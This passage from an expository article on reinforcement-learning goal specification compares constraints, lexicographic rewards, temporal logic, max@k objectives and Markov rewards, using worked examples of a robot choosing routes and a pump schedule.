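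Limits also help with the pump that should run either by day or by night, but not both. No single reward could separate its two acceptable policies from the others. But the discounted running time is 5.26 for "day only", 4.74 for "night only", 10 for "both" and 0 for "neither", so Alice can require it to lie between 4.7 and 5.3. However, a policy that runs the pump with probability one half in each period averages 5 and also meets this requirement, though it often floods or empties the tank. Miura found that constraints can express more sets of acceptable policies than a single reward can, but not every set.

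With such an objective, some convenient properties of ordinary MDPs disappear. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, by Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), points out that the best policy may have to be random and that no memoryless policy may be best from every starting point. What the robot should do in one place can depend on how often it starts in another. For example, if half of the runs start somewhere with no risk, the robot can take the short route every time it starts in the risky place, because the average risk is still 5%.

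Constraints also violate the independence axiom of utility theory. Alice prefers a coin toss between the two routes to either route on its own, but the axiom rules out preferring a mixture of two options to both of them.

### Strict priorities

A *lexicographic* reward is a list of numbers. The agent compares policies by their expected return on the first entry, and uses each later entry only to break ties. This suits a goal such as "be as safe as possible, and among equally safe policies be quick".

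Shakerinava and colleagues identify a condition, *Safety First*, that requires a second entry. Under this condition, some outcome is so bad that a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every safe option. This contradicts the continuity axiom. Suppose Alice ranks a fast trip above a slow trip and a slow trip above a catastrophe. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast trip and the catastrophe to be exactly as good as the slow trip. But any chance of catastrophe makes the gamble worse than the slow trip, and with no chance of it Alice gets the fast trip, which is better, so no such gamble exists.

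If Alice's preferences otherwise satisfy the classical axioms, two entries are enough. A safe outcome with utility u scores (0, u), and the catastrophe scores (−1, 0). An option with a 10% chance of catastrophe and an average utility of 100 when safe scores (−0.1, 90). It ranks below an option with a 5% chance of catastrophe and an average utility of 1 when safe, which scores (−0.05, 0.95).

Unlike constraints, lexicographic rewards keep the main convenience of ordinary ones. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if the agent discounts every entry, some deterministic, memoryless policy is best from every starting state. A Markov reward can make such a policy optimal, so the expressivity gap is zero in any one finite environment. For the two routes, a penalty above 60 minutes is enough, but it would have to exceed 6,000 minutes if the short route's risk were 0.1% instead of 10%. With a lexicographic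 reward, Alice states her priority once and doesn't have to recalculate a penalty for each environment.

The drawback is that the agent won't accept any added risk, however small, for a gain in the second entry. It would drive for ten hours to reduce the risk by one in a billion. Almost every real action carries some risk, so exact ties are rare and the second entry would seldom matter. Small errors in the estimated risk could then determine what the agent does. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon, and some earlier algorithms allow a little slack in each entry.

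### Formulas and arbitrary scores

*Linear temporal logic* describes a run with a formula built from words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Alice could write

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{fire} \;\wedge\; \Diamond\,\text{charger}$$

which means "never enter the fire, and eventually reach the charger". Every trajectory makes the formula true or false, and a policy's value is the probability that it comes out true. The form suits tasks defined by events and their order, where Alice has no use for numbers.

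The drawback is that a run either satisfies a formula or doesn't. If the wheels never slip, a robot that reaches the charger in four moves ties with one that wanders around for a year first. Subramani and colleagues note that when the environment and policies are deterministic, no formula can strictly rank three policies. Alice can add a deadline, but all trips that meet it still tie. Skalse and Abate explain that the logic also can't express modal tasks, because a formula describes only what happens in a run. Computation tree logic, which covers the different ways a run could continue, can express many of them.

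The most flexible numerical objective is a function that gives each policy any score Alice chooses. It can express "reach the charger in at least half of the runs", which no reward can, even one that depends on the full history. But an arbitrary score gives the agent no feedback on individual steps, and in general the agent may have no better method than trying policies one by one.

Scores that depend smoothly on a few expected returns are easier to handle. Skalse and Abate suggest that the agent estimate each return and adjust its policy to raise the score. The minimum of two returns isn't smooth, but they give a smooth substitute. For returns of 6 and 4, one version gives 4.24 instead of 4, and the agent still gains most by improving the smaller return.

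### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms in pairs. Formalism X can express formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ranking of policies that Y can. They settle all 289 ordered pairs, counting each formalism paired with itself, for memoryless policies that may act at random. Roughly, from least to most expressive, the order is:

| Level | Formalisms |
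|---|---|
| 1 | Markov rewards |
| 2 | Reward machines; long-run average reward; linear temporal logic; rewards with a bonus for how random the actions are; a function of one expected return |
| 3 | The average of any score for whole trajectories, and two equivalent forms |
| 4 | Any score based on discounted counts, and two equivalent forms |
| 5 | Any score for policies; any ranking based on discounted counts, and two equivalent forms |
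| 6 | Any ranking of policies |

No two of the five formalisms on level 2 can express each other. A long-run average ignores anything that happens only in the first million steps. A bonus for randomness can make an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy, which a reward machine can't do. A function of one expected return can express a threshold such as "at least half of the runs".

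Three of the five formalisms on level 2 include Markov rewards as a special case, but temporal logic and long-run averages do not. Scores for trajectories cover reward machines, long-run averages and temporal logic, while only level 4 covers the other two.

The two kinds of objective on level 5 are also incomparable. A score for policies can distinguish two policies that differ only in states they never visit, though that difference hardly matters. A ranking based on discounted counts can be lexicographic, and in general no single score can reproduce such a ranking.

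Some of these results depend on technicalities. Subramani and colleagues show that a function of one return can express any score for trajectories by choosing rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so that the function can map each return to its trajectory's score. On a computer with finite precision, different returns would soon become indistinguishable. Another equivalence needs one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 324 reward functions for the nine-cell room.

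The order in the table also changes when policies can use memory. Count-based rankings are near the top and reward machines near the bottom, but count-based rankings can then no longer express everything reward machines can. For example, a reward machine that remembers the previous period can distinguish a coin toss between the day-and-night pump's two acceptable policies from a coin toss between its two unacceptable ones, but an objective based on counts can't.

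Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable in general, but they don't measure the trade-off. With finitely many trajectories, level 3 already covers all preferences that satisfy the four classical axioms, so they question how much higher levels would add. Constraints give up independence and continuity, while lexicographic rewards give up only continuity.

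### The best of several attempts

Developers often let a language model make several attempts at a proof or a program and keep the best one. The measure *max@k* is the expected highest return among k attempts. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) shows that Markov policies can fall short of the best possible max@k. The paper's Markov policies may depend on the attempt number, but not on how earlier attempts went.

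In their example, an agent has two attempts and two methods. The safe method earns 0.5 but occasionally fails, here 10% of the time. The risky method has a 25% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing.

| Strategy | Expected best return |
|---|---|
| Risky both times | 0.438 |
| Safe both times | 0.495 |
| In each attempt, risky with a probability of 38% | 0.530 |
| Safe once and risky once, whatever happens | 0.588 |
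| Safe first, then risky only if the first attempt succeeded | 0.608 |

An agent that maximizes its average return per attempt always uses the safe method, which averages 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the risky one. The best strategy uses the risky method only after an earlier attempt has produced a return to fall back on. The difference between the last two rows is small, but Poiani and colleagues construct environments where, with many attempts, using the history raises the expected best return by about 24%.

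Of the whole history, the agent needs only the current state, the best return so far and the running total of the current attempt. Dropping either the best return or the running total can provably make the agent do worse. With this information in the state, a Markov reward can again express max@k. Alice can treat the k attempts as one long run and, at the end of each attempt, give the agent a reward equal to the amount by which it beats the previous best. These rewards add up to the highest return.

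That solution requires the model to make its attempts in sequence. If it makes them all in parallel with the same policy, no attempt can depend on the others, and the best policy is the random mix in the third row. No Markov reward for a single attempt makes that mix the only optimal policy.

Max@k is also harder to optimize. Poiani and colleagues prove that exact planning is computationally hard, though rounding the rewards gives a good approximation in reasonable time. Learning a nearly optimal policy takes about k times as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning. When each attempt rarely succeeds, even a tiny increase in its chance of success matters over many attempts, so the agent has to estimate small probabilities more precisely.

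### The case for Markov rewards

Abel and Ho point out that expressivity is only one question to ask about a language for goals. Much of the interest in Markov rewards comes from how easy they are to compute with. They allow *dynamic programming*, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. In the nine-cell room, with a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and γ = 0.9, the cells next to the charger have a value of 1, and the value is multiplied by 0.9 for each additional move away. The agent finds the best of 262,144 policies by updating a handful of state values a few times.

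This shortcut fails for the pump that waters two fields. Which field to water next depends on how much water each has already received, so the current state has no single value to pass back. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning rely on these state values, so a designer who does without them also loses decades of tested software and theory.

One description of a goal can also be more useful than another that means nearly the same thing. In an example from Abel and Ho, "cook at home more" is easier to plan for than "eat out less", because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of many restaurants to avoid. Abel and Ho suggest judging a goal language not only by what it can express, but also by how well its goals combine and generalize and how quickly an agent can learn from them.

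*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that some goals involve values with no common scale. It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. The same may be true of happiness and justice, or of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, but a reward function always ranks one above the other or scores them equally.

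The argument is a good reason to doubt that one number can capture every goal, but not a reason to prefer any of the alternatives above. All 17 formalisms in the comparison by Subramani and colleagues rank or tie every pair of policies, so none of them lets Alice leave two policies uncompared. Some multi-objective methods come closer by producing a range of policies with different trade-offs. A person still has to choose among them, but doesn't first have to fix an exchange rate for every case.

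### A limit in the wrong place

A designer can misuse any of these formalisms. Suppose Alice will accept a 1% chance of damage to the robot with a four-minute route and a ten-minute route. The right policy takes the short route in one run out of ten and averages 9.4 minutes. If she types 0.1 instead of 0.01 as the limit, the robot takes the short route every time and is damaged ten times as often as she intended. A constrained MDP could express her goal exactly, so the expressivity gap is zero and the whole loss is a design gap.

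Shakerinava and colleagues describe a similar choice between a path around an unsafe area and a shorter one through it. Either path can be the solution to the constrained problem, depending on the threshold.

A limit that is too strict can also fail. If Alice sets it to zero and even the long route has a 0.1% risk, no policy can meet it. She may also choose the right number but apply it to the wrong average, for example by limiting the risk over all runs when she meant the limit to hold for every starting place.

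Lexicographic rewards have no threshold, but Alice can put the entries in the wrong order. If travel time comes first, the robot will take the four-minute route with a 10% risk even when a risk-free route takes one second longer.
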